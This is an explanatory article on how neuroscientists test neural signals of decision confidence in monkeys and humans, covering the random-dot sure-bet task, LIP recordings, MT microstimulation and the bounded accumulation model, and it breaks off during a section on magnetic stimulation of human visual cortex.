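# Testing neural signals of confidence and uncertainty by stimulating and silencing them

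## What is a neural confidence signal, and why is decoding one not enough?

A neural confidence signal is brain activity from which an observer can estimate how likely an animal's decision is to be correct. Confidence here means an estimate of the probability that a decision, already made or being made, is correct. Uncertainty, by contrast, is how widely belief is spread over the possible states of the world, before or without any choice. A monkey that glimpses a shape in the grass may be uncertain whether it is a leopard or a log, but its confidence is about a particular decision, such as judging that the shape is a log.

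Since about 2008, neuroscientists have found such signals in several brain regions of monkeys and rats. They record neurons with electrodes while the animal makes a decision, then check whether the activity differed between decisions the animal was confident in and decisions it was not. Such a correlation does not show whether the animal uses the activity to judge its own decision. The neurons might feed the circuit that produces the judgment, or they might carry similar information without affecting the judgment. To find out, experimenters stimulate or silence the neurons and see whether the animal's confidence changes. A similar problem arises for artificial neural networks, whose internal activity researchers can alter directly.

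### The random-dot task and the sure bet

Much of this work relies on one visual task. A monkey fixes its gaze on a central point while dots flicker in a circular patch. Some of the dots step in a common direction, say leftward, and the rest jump to random places. The monkey judges the common direction and answers with a saccade, a quick eye movement, to one of two targets. Motion coherence is the share of dots that move together. *A population representation of the confidence in a decision* (Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2025) analysed a version of the task in which coherence is the probability that a dot reappears 40 milliseconds later displaced in the direction of motion rather than at a random position. Coherence ranged from 0 to 51.2%. The judgment is easy at the top of that range, but at 0% there is no right answer, and the experimenters reward either choice half of the time.

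That gives a choice but no measure of how sure the monkey was. Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, got at the missing quantity by adding a sure-bet option, a third response that earns a small certain reward instead of a gamble on being right. Taking it is called opting out. A trial runs like this:

1. The monkey fixates the central point, and two direction targets appear on opposite sides of the screen.
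2. The dots move for between 100 and 900 milliseconds and then vanish.
3. A delay of 1.2 to 1.8 seconds follows, during which the monkey has to keep its gaze still.
4. On a random half of trials, a third target, the sure bet, appears 500 to 750 milliseconds into the delay.
5. The central point goes out, and the monkey looks at the target it wants.

A correct direction choice earned a full liquid reward, while an error led to no reward and a short time-out. The sure bet always gave about 80% of the full reward. The experimenters adjusted this ratio so that the monkeys would choose the sure bet on nearly half of the trials that offered it. While the dots were moving, the monkey could not know whether the sure bet would be offered, so it had to decide on a direction on every trial.

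Over about 150,000 trials, the two monkeys opted out more often when the motion was weak or brief. This alone proves little, since an animal could learn that faint motion is less often rewarded. A more informative test compares accuracy on trials where the monkey declined the sure bet with accuracy on trials where the bet was never offered. Suppose the monkey gets 70% of trials right at a certain coherence and duration. If it opts out only because it recognises the display as a hard one, the trials it gives up are a random sample, and it will still get 70% of the rest right. Accuracy on the rest can rise only if the monkey opts out disproportionately on trials it would have got wrong. To do that, it needs information that varies from trial to trial even when the difficulty is fixed.

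Accuracy did rise, at almost every combination of motion strength and duration. But two movies with the same motion strength differ by chance, and the monkey might have recognized the ones whose motion happened to be clearer. To rule this out, Kiani and Shadlen replayed an identical sequence of dots on half of the trials at each motion strength in 114 of their 200 sessions. Accuracy still rose on those trials. Noise in the monkey's nervous system made the same movie more convincing on some trials than on others, and the monkey bet accordingly. In their 2014 review, *Predicting the Accuracy of a Decision*, Fetsch, Kiani and Shadlen treat this as strong evidence that the monkey assesses the reliability of its internal evidence and does not merely sort trials into easy and hard.

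### Three brain areas and three terms

Area MT is a region of visual cortex whose neurons respond to particular directions of motion. MT and its neighbour MST supply the moment-by-moment evidence in the dot task. Area LIP, in parietal cortex, is active while a monkey plans an eye movement. When the monkey will use that movement to report a judgment about the dots, LIP activity ramps up as evidence accumulates. The pulvinar is the largest nucleus of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and connects with many visual areas. Researchers have recorded confidence signals in the pulvinar too.

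A decision variable is the running total of evidence whose sign gives the choice. Each moment of dot motion adds very noisy evidence for left or right until the total reaches a stopping level or the dots disappear. For years researchers could detect signs of this total in LIP only by averaging over many trials, which removes the noise that makes one decision differ from the next. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues, in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded from up to 203 LIP neurons at once and found that a fluctuating weighted sum of their activity predicted the choice and reaction time on individual trials.

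Decoding means using a fitted statistical model to predict a quantity, such as a choice or whether it was correct, from recorded neural activity. The usual model here is logistic regression, which assigns each neuron a weight, adds up the weighted spike counts and converts the sum into a probability.

Choice probability, an older measure, expresses how well a single neuron's activity predicts the animal's choice when the stimulus is held fixed. To compute it, researchers take trials with the same ambiguous stimulus, group the neuron's firing rates by what the animal chose, and calculate how often a rate drawn from one group exceeds a rate drawn from the other. *Defining the V5/MT neuronal pool for perceptual decisions* (V5 is another name for MT) explains that a value near 1 means the neuron nearly always fires more when the animal picks the neuron's preferred stimulus, a value near 0 means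 the reverse, and 0.5 means no relation. Because the stimulus does not change, a value away from 0.5 must come from something in the brain. But choice probability is still a correlation, so a neuron with a high value may not have contributed to the choice.

### What recordings from LIP have found

Kiani and Shadlen recorded from 70 LIP neurons during the sure-bet task. They placed one direction target in each neuron's response field, the region of space to which its activity is tied, and the other target across the screen. Firing climbed before the monkey chose the target in the response field and stayed low before it chose the opposite target. When the monkey later opted out, firing had already settled between these levels before the sure bet appeared. In the last 200 milliseconds before the sure bet appeared, firing on these trials was lower than before a choice into the response field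 by about a fifth of the neuron's baseline rate, and higher than before a choice of the opposite target by nearly as much.

An intermediate average firing rate before opting out could come from mixing trials with high firing and trials with low firing, each reflecting a definite decision. But the rates varied significantly less across trials than such a mixture would produce. Weak motion could also cause both intermediate activity and opting out, without any link between the two. To test this, Kiani and Shadlen subtracted from each trial the average response to its motion strength and direction. The remaining fluctuations still predicted whether the monkey would take the sure bet, including on trials with identical dots.

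They also recorded from 19 neurons whose response fields contained the sure-bet target but not the direction targets. The activity of these neurons did not predict opting out until the sure-bet target appeared. This counts against the idea that the monkey treated the task as a three-way choice and was already planning to look at the sure-bet target. The intermediate firing occurred in the neurons that tracked the left-right decision.

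In a model that linked these findings, the decision variable and the elapsed time together determine the probability of being right, and the animal opts out when that probability falls below a criterion. The model's three free parameters were fitted to how often the monkeys opted out and to their accuracy when no bet was available. It then closely predicted their accuracy after they declined the bet (R² = 0.95). Kiani and Shadlen thought it likely that the computation of certainty passes from LIP to brain structures that anticipate reward, but the recordings don't establish that direction.

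Zylberberg and Shadlen extended decoding to animals that had never been asked to report confidence. They reanalysed the recordings of Steinemann and colleagues, in which two monkeys made 17,826 decisions about moving dots. The monkeys answered whenever they were ready, and the task offered no sure bet or wager. Zylberberg and Shadlen trained a logistic decoder to predict whether a choice would be correct, using spike counts from LIP neurons whose response fields covered a choice target. The counts came from a 100-millisecond window ending 50 milliseconds before the eye movement. They tested the decoder only on trials left out of the fit.

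The area under the curve was 0.72. Given a randomly chosen correct trial and a randomly chosen error, the decoder assigns the correct trial a higher probability of being correct about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A decoder that used only the monkey's eye position reached 0.57. Left and right choices were much easier to decode, at 0.96, but the weights used to decode choice reached only 0.57 when applied to accuracy. The two decoders weight the same neurons differently.

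This surprised the researchers, because the average firing of these neurons reaches about the same level just before every eye movement to their target, regardless of motion strength or decision time. The average hides differences between cells that the decoder uses. Some cells fire more after strong motion and quick decisions, and others fire more after slow decisions. The mean activity of each group, just two numbers per trial, was enough to recover most of the information about accuracy.

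Zylberberg and Shadlen had no confidence reports from the monkey to compare with the decoded signal, so they used human reports from a similar experiment. They set the cutoff between high and low so that 61% of decisions counted as high confidence, the same rate as in the human subjects. As in the human reports, confidence was higher for stronger motion and lower for slow decisions and errors. They caution that the presence of this information "does not imply that the monkey exploits it", but they give some reason to think it might, mainly that the decoder is simple enough for other brain areas to compute the same sum and that its output behaves like human confidence.

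This is only partly reassuring. A weighted sum is easy to compute, but that does not show that any neuron computes this one. The likeness to human confidence is also somewhat expected. Motion strength and reaction time both predict accuracy, and this population carries information about both (it separated slow from fast decisions with an area of 0.85). A decoder trained on accuracy will therefore tend to find a mixture of the two, and human confidence also varies with both. The task also cannot separate confidence from the expectation of reward, as the authors acknowledge.

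In their 2024 preprint *Neural basis of concurrent deliberation toward a choice and degree of confidence*, Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch obtained a confidence report on every trial. Their monkeys made a single eye movement to one of four targets to report both a direction (left or right) and a wager on it (high or low). A correct high bet earned more juice than a correct low bet. A wrong high bet led to a delay of two to three seconds, while a wrong low bet carried no penalty. The monkeys judged direction better on high bets, again even when the dot movie was identical. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch acknowledge that part of this variation might count as attention, which is fair, since an animal that noticed its own lapses would also bet low on its worst trials.

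They recorded 407 LIP neurons and trained one decoder for the choice and another for the wager. Both decoders began to perform better than chance about 200 milliseconds after the dots started moving, and they improved together. This fits one stream of evidence informing the choice and the wager in parallel, and is evidence against the animal settling the choice first and considering its confidence afterwards. The weights of the two decoders were modestly correlated across neurons (0.18 in one monkey, 0.21 in the other), with no sign of separate groups of choice cells and confidence cells. On trials with 0% coherence, where the dots had no net motion, the choice was easier to decode when the wager decoder predicted a high bet. These results are all predictions from recordings, so the abstract of a later version, *Neural basis of concurrent deliberation toward a choice and confidence judgment*,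 presents LIP as a "candidate" substrate.

The way an animal has to respond also affects what can be decoded from LIP. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) trained monkeys to signal with one eye movement that they had decided, and only later, with another, what they had decided. Largely separate groups of LIP neurons carried these two pieces of information, whereas a single group carries both in the ordinary task. A signal that looks like a fixed property of an area may therefore partly reflect the report the experimenter chose to train, which is another reason to be careful about inferring a function from a decoder.

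### Ways of stimulating and silencing neurons

The methods for intervening differ in how much tissue they reach and for how long, and those differences limit what a result can mean.

Microstimulation passes a small current through an electrode to excite nearby neurons. The direct effect of a weak current stays within a fraction of a millimetre of the tip, although the current also excites fibres passing nearby. The effect starts within milliseconds and ends when the current does, so an experimenter can stimulate on a random half of trials and compare them with the rest.

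Inactivation, the temporary silencing of neurons, is mostly slower. The standard drug is muscimol, which activates the brain's own inhibitory receptors. About a microlitre quiets a patch of tissue a few millimetres across. According to *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision*, experimenters can measure the effect on behaviour immediately, and the animal recovers completely within about a day. But experimenters cannot turn the drug off between trials, so they have to compare whole blocks or sessions. Reversible silencing has overturned conclusions drawn from permanent damage. When Wurtz and Goldberg destroyed parts of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure full of neurons that fire before saccades, the main lasting deficit was that saccades started late. Hikosaka and Wurtz later silenced the same structure with muscimol, and researchers had to reassess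 its role.

To cool brain tissue, surgeons implant a small metal or plastic loop against the surface of the brain and pump cold fluid through it. *Methods matter*, a primer on these techniques, recommends cooling for large regions of cortex. It needs direct access to the tissue, so it is a poor choice for deep structures such as the pulvinar.

Optogenetics, the fastest reversible method, uses a virus to make neurons produce light-sensitive proteins, so that light can excite or suppress them. *Fast and reversible neural inactivation in macaque cortex by optogenetic stimulation* argues that speed matters because an animal whose performance suffers may try new strategies for getting its reward, which may change how information flows through its brain. The experimenter then studies a different process from the one they meant to interrupt. However, early optogenetic silencing had small effects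 on monkeys' behaviour. One alternative is to use light to excite an area's inhibitory neurons, which then silence the rest.

Engineered receptors known as DREADDs are also delivered by virus, but are activated by a drug instead of light. *Genetic Approaches for Neural Circuits Dissection in Non-human Primates* rates their precision as low in time (minutes to hours) and fairly low in space, but their effects on behaviour as stronger than those of optogenetics. In *Single caudate neurons encode temporally discounted value for formulating motivation for action*, the experimenters expected silencing from about 15 to 120 minutes after the injection, and in *Using Inhibitory DREADDs to Silence LC Neurons in Monkeys* no effect remained after 24 hours. *Longitudinal assessment of DREADD expression and efficacy in the monkey brain*, which covers 17 monkeys, found that the receptors themselves stay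 effective for about two years, and up to three in some animals. In *PET imaging-guided chemogenetic silencing reveals a critical role of primate rostromedial caudate*, two slow methods, muscimol and DREADDs, changed behaviour in similar ways when used at the same site, a region involved in evaluating reward.

### Present, influential or necessary

Decoding can show that a signal is present in a brain area, meaning that an observer can read it from recordings there. It cannot show whether the signal influences behaviour or is necessary for it. A signal influences behaviour if changing it alone changes what the animal does, and it is necessary if the animal cannot behave the same way without it.

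Suppose the circuit that decides whether to take the sure bet gets its evidence from another area, and LIP only receives a copy. Kiani and Shadlen's recordings could have come out the same, but neither stimulating nor silencing LIP would change how often the monkey takes the bet. Now suppose the circuit averages evidence from LIP and a second area. Stimulating LIP would change how often the monkey takes the bet, but silencing it might do little because the second area would still supply evidence. LIP's signal would then influence the choice without being necessary for it. Both interventions should have a clear effect only if LIP is the sole source of evidence.

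Real interventions are imprecise. Electrical stimulation imposes a pattern of activity that may never occur naturally. If it has an effect, this shows that the rest of the brain responds to that pattern, but the animal's own activity may not have the same effect. A drug that silences neurons removes everything they do, not only the signal decoded from them.

A monkey that sees the dots less well should opt out more often, even if it can still judge its own decisions as well as before. Experimenters therefore have to measure choices and opting out in the same sessions. If an intervention changes the evidence itself, accuracy and opting out should change together, by amounts that a model of the decision can predict. If silencing an area changes opting out but not accuracy, the area may contribute something to confidence that the choice does not need, or it may only affect how much the animal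 wants a guaranteed reward.

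## Does stimulating motion-sensitive cortex change confidence as well as choice?

When experimenters pass a weak current through area MT, monkeys change both what they choose and when they opt out, and the two changes match in size. MT suited this test because neuroscientists already knew what its neurons contribute to the dot task and could shift that contribution in a chosen direction.

### Earlier experiments on choice and speed

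More than 90% of MT neurons respond selectively to a direction of motion, and neurons with the same preferred direction sit together in columns. A current weak enough to stay mostly within one column therefore excites mostly neurons that prefer the same direction. Salzman, Britten and Newsome used this arrangement in an experiment described in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990). They picked sites where the preferred direction stayed constant over at least 150 micrometres of electrode travel, then applied 10 microamps, which directly excites neurons within about 85 micrometres of the tip. The current ran on half of the trials, for as long as the dots moved.

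The current significantly changed choices at 30 of the 62 sites tested in three monkeys, and at 29 of those 30 the monkey chose the neurons' preferred direction more often. The size of such an effect can be expressed as the additional percentage of dots that would have to move in the preferred direction to change the choices by the same amount. This was 7.7% at one site and 20.1% at another.

The effect was also local. At one site, the neurons' preferred direction reversed abruptly along the electrode's path, and stimulating two points 250 micrometres apart, one on each side of the reversal, biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions. The effect shrank greatly or vanished when the dots appeared outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons covered. If the current had merely pushed the eyes towards one target, it should have worked wherever the dots were. The current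 therefore probably altered the evidence about motion rather than the eye movement that reported the choice.

Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) repeated the experiment with two monkeys that could answer as soon as they were ready. They analyzed the 15 of 20 sites where the current clearly biased choices. With the current on, the monkeys chose the preferred direction just under 40 milliseconds sooner and the opposite direction later, by 44 milliseconds in one monkey and 58 in the other.

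The slowing is the more informative result. Even with the current on, the monkeys chose the direction opposite to the stimulated neurons' preference on about a third of trials. If the current determined the choice on some trials and had no effect on the others, these opposite choices should have taken the usual time. If the brain kept two separate tallies, one for each direction, they would have looked faster than usual, because only the quickest could have finished before the other tally, which the current was speeding up. Since they were slower, the stimulated neurons' activity must have counted as evidence against the opposite direction as well as for their own. Ditterich and colleagues conclude that the brain accumulates the difference in activity between the two groups of neurons, and that it probably computes this difference after MT, since MT neurons with opposite preferences hardly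 inhibit each other.

They also converted the effects into equivalent motion. In one monkey, the current had the same effect as an extra 13.7% coherence when estimated from choices and 11.6% when estimated from response times. In the other, the estimates were 27.7% and 17.4%. But sites with a large effect on one measure also had a large effect on the other (r = 0.97), as expected if the current changed a single quantity that governs both.

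### Stimulating while the monkey can opt out

Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, asked whether confidence also depends on that quantity. They gave two monkeys the dot task with a sure bet and stimulated 63 sites, 32 in MT and 31 in the adjoining area MST, over 53,134 trials. They pooled the data from the two areas because stimulation affected choice similarly in both.

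Currents of 5 to 10 microamps ran on a random half of trials, whether or not the sure bet would be available. The current started 40 milliseconds after the dots appeared and stopped 40 milliseconds after they vanished, to allow for the time visual signals take to reach these areas. The monkey did not find out whether it could choose the sure bet until at least half a second after the dots vanished, when the current had already stopped.

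Rewards depended only on the dots' motion. If the dots moved left and the current led the monkey to answer right, the monkey got no juice and had to wait five or six seconds for the next trial. It therefore had an incentive to disregard the current if it could.

The monkeys opted out at similar rates with and without the current. The rates varied from site to site but were closely correlated (r = 0.88), and the average was, if anything, slightly lower with the current on. Although the current produces unnatural activity, it did not make every stimulated trial so strange that the monkeys opted out whenever they could.

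The current did change which trials the monkeys opted out of. Without it, they opted out most often when the motion was weak and its direction was hardest to judge, and less often as motion in either direction got stronger. A graph of opting out against motion strength, with opposite directions at opposite ends, is therefore bell-shaped. The current shifted this curve sideways. The monkeys opted out less when the dots moved in the stimulated neurons' preferred direction and more when they moved the opposite way. These changes nearly cancel in the average, so the overall rate hardly changed.

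The curve for direction choices shifted the same way. With or without the current, the monkeys chose the sure bet most often at the motion strength where their direction choices were evenly split. Across the 63 sites, the shift in the sure-bet curve correlated strongly with the shift in the choice curve (r = 0.87), although the effects varied widely in size.

Fetsch and colleagues also found that the current shifted direction choices by the same amount whether or not the sure bet was available. If the current had sometimes given the monkey an odd impression that it did not trust, the monkey would have used the sure bet to escape those trials, and the direction choices that remained would have shown less influence from the current.

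On stimulated trials, too, the monkeys were more accurate after declining the sure bet, so they were still identifying their weaker decisions when part of the evidence was artificial. This would be hard to explain if the current simply forced the preferred answer on some fraction of trials, regardless of the other evidence.

The current's effects did not perfectly match those of natural motion. The current made the monkeys about 17% less sensitive to motion and slightly lowered the peak of the sure-bet curve, which the researchers attribute to noise that the current added to the evidence.

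The monkeys' attempt to compensate for the stimulation suggests that they could not tell when the current was on, or at least that they did not use this information. They developed a bias against the stimulated direction and applied it to every trial, which prevented some errors when the current was on but caused extra errors when it was off. If they could have picked out the stimulated trials, they would have done better to correct only those. Fetsch and colleagues still do not rule out that the monkeys detected the current, because other experimenters have trained monkeys to detect stimulation in several brain areas.

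### A stronger current and a real change in the dots

Another possible explanation for the flat overall rate of opting out is that the monkeys were unwilling to take the sure bet more than a certain share of the time, however unsure they felt. To check, the researchers needed a current that made the task harder. At eight sites in one monkey, they followed the usual block of trials with a block at 75 microamps, ten times the current they had just used there. A current that strong spreads to columns with many different preferred directions, so it blurs the contrast between the two directions instead of favouring one.

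Accuracy fell, and the monkey took the sure bet on 49% of the trials that offered it, up from 45%. This time the bell mainly widened, because most of the extra opting out came when the motion was strong and the monkey would normally have been confident. A rise of four percentage points in one animal is modest, but it is enough to show that the monkey could report lower confidence under stimulation, which makes the absence of a rise at low current more meaningful.

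The other control replaced the current with extra motion in the dots. In 42 sessions, the computer added a fixed amount of coherence in one direction, between 5% and 40% depending on the session. Like the current, this addition did not change which direction was rewarded. If the brain treats the current as extra motion, real extra motion should produce the same pattern.

Adding real motion largely reproduced the effects of stimulation. The choice and sure-bet curves both shifted by about the amount of coherence added. As with stimulation, the shift in choices was similar with and without the sure bet, and accuracy was better when the monkeys declined it. Unlike stimulation, real motion did not reduce sensitivity or lower the peak of the sure-bet curve. The reward rules and the monkeys' compensating bias were present in both experiments, so those two small effects came from the current itself.

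### The bounded accumulation model

To compare choices and bets quantitatively, Fetsch and colleagues used a bounded accumulation model, the same type Kiani and Shadlen had applied to their recordings. The model defines the decision variable, *x*, precisely.

At each moment the model adds a random number to *x*. The numbers come from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean, or drift, of

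drift = *k* × *C*

where *C* is the motion coherence, positive for the preferred direction and negative for the opposite one, and *k* is a constant that converts coherence into evidence. With strong motion the total climbs or falls steadily. With weak motion it wanders, and may well end up on the wrong side of zero. Accumulation ends when *x* reaches one of two bounds, +*B* or −*B*, or when the dots vanish.

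In the model, confidence is the log odds that the monkey's choice is correct, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of being correct. When the sure bet is available, the monkey takes it if the log odds fall below a criterion, θ. The fitted value of θ was 0.609, which corresponds to odds of about 1.84 to 1, so the model predicts that a monkey opts out when its chance of being right is less than about 65%.

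This is a sensible place for the criterion. The sure bet gave between 64% and 82% of the full reward, depending on the monkey and the session. Ignoring the time-outs, a monkey would get the most juice on average by opting out whenever its chance of being right was below that percentage. By that standard, the monkeys were slightly too willing to gamble.

The log odds depend on elapsed time as well as on *x* because the monkey does not know in advance how strong the motion will be on a given trial. A large total that builds up quickly is a sign of strong motion, and a choice based on it is probably right. If the same total takes much longer to build up, the motion was probably weak and noise had more time to carry the total in the wrong direction, so the choice deserves less confidence.

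In their review, Fetsch and colleagues describe a separate test of this idea in six people. The participants judged whether dots were moving up or down and showed their confidence by where along the target they looked. On some trials the experimenters briefly played the movie backwards, which cancelled roughly the previous 160 milliseconds of evidence. Decisions on these trials took longer and were about as accurate as before, but people reported less confidence in them, so decision time itself seems to affect confidence.

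In the human data, motion strength affected confidence even after allowing for decision time. A model with a single total can't explain this. If people answer when the total reaches a fixed bound, every decision ends with the same amount of evidence, and only time can separate confident decisions from doubtful ones. The researchers therefore used two totals, one for each direction, racing to a bound. Confidence then depends on how long the race took and how far behind the losing total was when it ended. A single total was adequate for the stimulation experiment because the monkeys had to wait for the dots to vanish, and many of their decisions ended before *x* had reached a bound.

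### Predicting choices from bets

In the model, stimulation can add a constant, δ*C*, to the coherence, so that the drift becomes *k* × (*C* + δ*C*), and it can change the variance of the noise. It cannot change the criterion θ or how the accumulated evidence and elapsed time translate into log odds. These restrictions express the hypothesis that the brain handles activity caused by the current exactly as it handles activity caused by the dots.

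The researchers fitted the model in stages:

1. They used the trials without stimulation, both direction choices and sure bets, to set the basic properties of the decision process.
2. They estimated the two effects of stimulation from the sure-bet choices on stimulated trials, without using any of the direction choices on those trials.
3. They used the result to predict the direction choices on stimulated trials, with and without the sure bet on offer.

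The fitted offset was 0.112, so the current acted like an extra 11.2% coherence in the preferred direction. Suppose the stimulated neurons prefer rightward motion and 12.8% of the dots move left. Ignoring the small term for the monkeys' bias, the effective coherence is −12.8 + 11.2 = −1.6%. This leftward signal is so weak that the monkey will choose right almost half of the time, and it should take the sure bet nearly as often as it ever does. If 12.8% of the dots move right instead, the effective coherence is 12.8 + 11.2 = 24%, which is close to the experiment's next difficulty level, 25.6%, where the monkeys rarely err and seldom take the sure bet. Dots with no net motion act like 11.2% motion to the right, so the monkey should decline the sure bet and choose right more readily than it would without stimulation.

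The predicted direction choices closely matched the real ones. The researchers also correctly predicted how much more sensitive to motion the monkeys would be after declining the sure bet. They could therefore work out from the bets alone how far the current had moved the monkeys' direction choices.

That is a stronger result than the correlation across sites. The correlation could be 0.87 even if the current affected choices twice as much as bets at every site, but the model's prediction would then have failed because it requires the same offset to account for both. The fit pooled trials from both monkeys and all 63 sites, so it could hide differences between sites. The correlation largely makes up for this because it compares individual sites.

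Fetsch and colleagues also tried versions of the model in which the current changed the criterion for opting out, θ. A current that made the monkey more cautious would raise θ, and the monkey would opt out more often for motion in both directions. They found that the main data did not justify the extra parameter.

### What would have counted against a shared signal

Fetsch and colleagues argue that stimulation could easily have changed the evidence without changing confidence, because the circuits that compute confidence might not have responded normally to such an unnatural pattern of activity.

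If stimulation had shifted the choice curve by 11.2% but left the sure-bet curve in place, the monkeys would have been close to guessing when 12.8% of the dots moved against the stimulated direction. They would still have gambled as if they had seen clear motion, and lost nearly half of those gambles. Their confidence would have had to come from something the current did not reach, perhaps a second source of information about the dots. Alternatively, the monkeys could have gambled unusually often on choices that the current had pushed them towards.

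A loss of the accuracy benefit would also have been evidence against a shared signal. If the monkeys had kept opting out at the normal rate, but no longer on the trials they were most likely to get wrong, that would have suggested that stimulation disrupted the assessment of the choice while leaving the choice process working. None of these outcomes would have cast doubt on the earlier findings about choice and speed, which concern only the decision.

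### Why confidence may still need steps of its own

The current acts before both the choice and the bet. One circuit might accumulate evidence and use the total for both, or a second circuit might receive a copy of the total and compute confidence from it without influencing the choice. Extra evidence from MT would shift choices and bets the same way in either case. The experiment can therefore show that confidence draws on the same sensory evidence as choice, but not that the same neurons turn that evidence into both.

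In the model, choosing a direction requires only the sign of *x*. Deciding whether to opt out also requires tracking elapsed time, calculating the odds of being right, and comparing them with the value of the guaranteed reward. Some part of the brain has to do the equivalent of these extra steps, and damage there could change how often a monkey opts out without changing its direction choices.

It is not known where in the brain this happens. Fetsch and colleagues consider LIP a possible site because its neurons carry information about both elapsed time and accumulated evidence. But they note that LIP accumulates evidence for decisions about where to look, so the brain would have to get its confidence from elsewhere when an animal reports a decision in some other way. They also think other brain areas could use their proposed mechanism to build a more general confidence signal.

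Even the accumulation step is inferred from behaviour. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of stimulation in visual cortex, points out that testing it directly would require recording from LIP while stimulating MT. If the model is right, stimulation should make LIP activity ramp up or down just as extra dots would.

The evidence is better against one kind of later processing, in which the animal settles its choice first and its confidence afterwards. The sure-bet task is poorly suited to testing this because a monkey that opts out never reveals which direction it would have chosen, a problem the four-target task avoids. Besides the LIP recordings, *Neural basis of concurrent deliberation toward a choice and confidence judgment* reports that a model in which evidence feeds both judgments at the same time fitted the monkeys' behaviour well, while a model in which one judgment follows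 the other did not. This still allows for a separate confidence circuit, provided it works in parallel with the choice.

Opting out is also an imperfect measure of what the monkey believes about the dots. The bias the monkeys developed against the stimulated direction also appeared in their bets. On trials without the current, they opted out most when weak motion in the stimulated direction just offset the bias. In their review, Fetsch and colleagues doubt that the bias changed what the monkeys saw. They think the monkeys expected the two direction targets to be rewarded equally often, and favored the other target when the current led them to choose one too often. A monkey's bet may therefore reflect how sure it is that a response will be rewarded, which usually, but not always, matches how sure it is about the motion.

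Rewards can also alter the effect of the current. Cicmil, Cumming and colleagues (2015), in *Reward modulates the effect of visual cortical microstimulation on perceptual decisions*, found that stimulating MT shifted monkeys' choices less when a larger reward was available. The 11.2% coherence figure therefore depends on more than the stimulated tissue, and might have been different with other rewards. This does not undermine the comparison between choices and bets, because the ratio between the sure and the full reward stayed constant within each experiment and the current was applied at random.

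Stimulating MT shows that its signals can influence confidence, but not how much the monkey relies on them. Silencing MT can help test that reliance. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* reports that suppressing MT neurons with light also biased both choice and confidence, but only temporarily.

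## Do these tests reach uncertainty, or only the strength of evidence?

Stimulating MT tested whether confidence follows the strength of the evidence, but not whether the monkey tracks how reliable that evidence is, because shifting the evidence would change confidence even in a brain with no estimate of its own uncertainty.

A machine could add up the evidence for left and right and keep only the total. It would choose by the sign of the total and opt out when the total was close to zero, without measuring how noisy the evidence was. If an experimenter added a constant amount of evidence for right, the machine would opt out less when the dots moved right and more when they moved left, as Fetsch and colleagues saw in their monkeys. Their model also uses elapsed time, but the machine could do the same with a fixed table, learned from past trials, of how often each total at each time led to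 a correct choice.

To test uncertainty, an experimenter has to change how reliable the evidence is, meaning how much it varies at a fixed motion strength, and then check whether the animal takes the change into account.

### How far an informed observer should adjust

Suppose the dots move left or right equally often, always at the same strength. The total at the end of a trial, *x*, comes from a normal distribution with variance σ² and a mean of +μ for rightward motion or −μ for leftward motion. Comparing the heights of the two bell curves at *x* gives the log odds that the motion was rightward:

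log odds = 2μ*x* / σ²

The same total therefore deserves less confidence when the variance is larger. An observer who opts out below some fixed log odds θ must do so whenever *x* lies within θσ²/2μ of zero, so doubling the variance doubles the width of this opt-out zone. The rule is more complicated when an experiment mixes several motion strengths, but the zone still has to widen as the variance grows.

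The current in MT happened to provide a small test, because it seemed to make the evidence noisier as well as shifting it. In the fitted model, stimulation raised the variance from 1 to 1.237, while adding real motion to the dots raised it only to 1.039. To see what this should do to opting out, we can consider trials on which the evidence has no net direction, so that the total is centred on zero. We assume that without the current the monkey opts out when the total is within one standard deviation of zero.

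| Variance | Opt-out zone | Trials opted out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1 | 68% |
| 1.237 | ±1 (unchanged) | 63% |
| 1.237 | ±1.112 (grows with the standard deviation) | 68% |
| 1.237 | ±1.237 (grows with the variance) | 73% |

An observer who knows about the noise should opt out more often, on 73% of trials. If the observer doesn't know about it, the worse evidence should make them more confident, because noise spreads out the totals and more of them land outside the opt-out zone. They should then opt out less often, on 63% of trials.

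The monkeys opted out slightly less when the motion was most ambiguous, so they did not fully allow for the noise. They may still have partly allowed for it, since in this example opt-outs would also drop if the zone widened by less than about 11%.

A better reason to think the criterion did not change comes from the fitted model, which held it fixed. The noise that Fetsch and colleagues estimated from the bets alone also largely accounted for the monkeys' reduced sensitivity to motion in their direction choices. If the monkeys had become more cautious on stimulated trials, the noise estimated from their bets would have been too low, and the model would have predicted more accurate choices than the monkeys made.

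The monkey opted out more in the 75-microamp control, but this is not evidence that it tracked reliability. The stronger current probably weakened the signal, leaving the total closer to zero, so the simple machine would also opt out more.

### Magnetic stimulation of human visual cortex

Two experiments on people used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held against the head induces a brief current in the cortex beneath it. In *Direct injection of noise to the visual cortex decreases accuracy* (2012), Rahnev, Maniscalco and colleagues showed volunteers a tiny bar for 33 milliseconds. The volunteers pressed one of four keys to report both the bar's tilt (left or right) and their confidence (high or low). A TMS pulse came 100 milliseconds after the bar appeared. In half of the blocks of trials, it went to the visual cortex at the back of the head. In the other half, it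 went to the top of the head as a control, where it should produce the same click and tap without affecting vision.

The pulses were weak, at 80% of the strength that made each person see phosphenes, which are illusory flashes of light. The researchers needed phosphenes to find the right spot on the head and on the screen, so they excluded four of the eleven volunteers because they saw none. They excluded a fifth for performing at chance.

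In all six of the others, pulses to visual cortex reduced d′, which measures how well a person tells two stimuli apart. It is the distance between the averages of the internal signals the two stimuli produce, divided by the signals' standard deviation. The average drop was 0.16, or about 2.5% fewer correct answers. Yet confidence rose in five of the six and did not change in the other.

A weaker signal would have lowered confidence along with accuracy. In the best of five models, the signal stayed the same and the standard deviation rose by about 12%, close to the 11% implied by the monkey experiment. A 12% rise would lower a d′ of 1.5 by 0.16.

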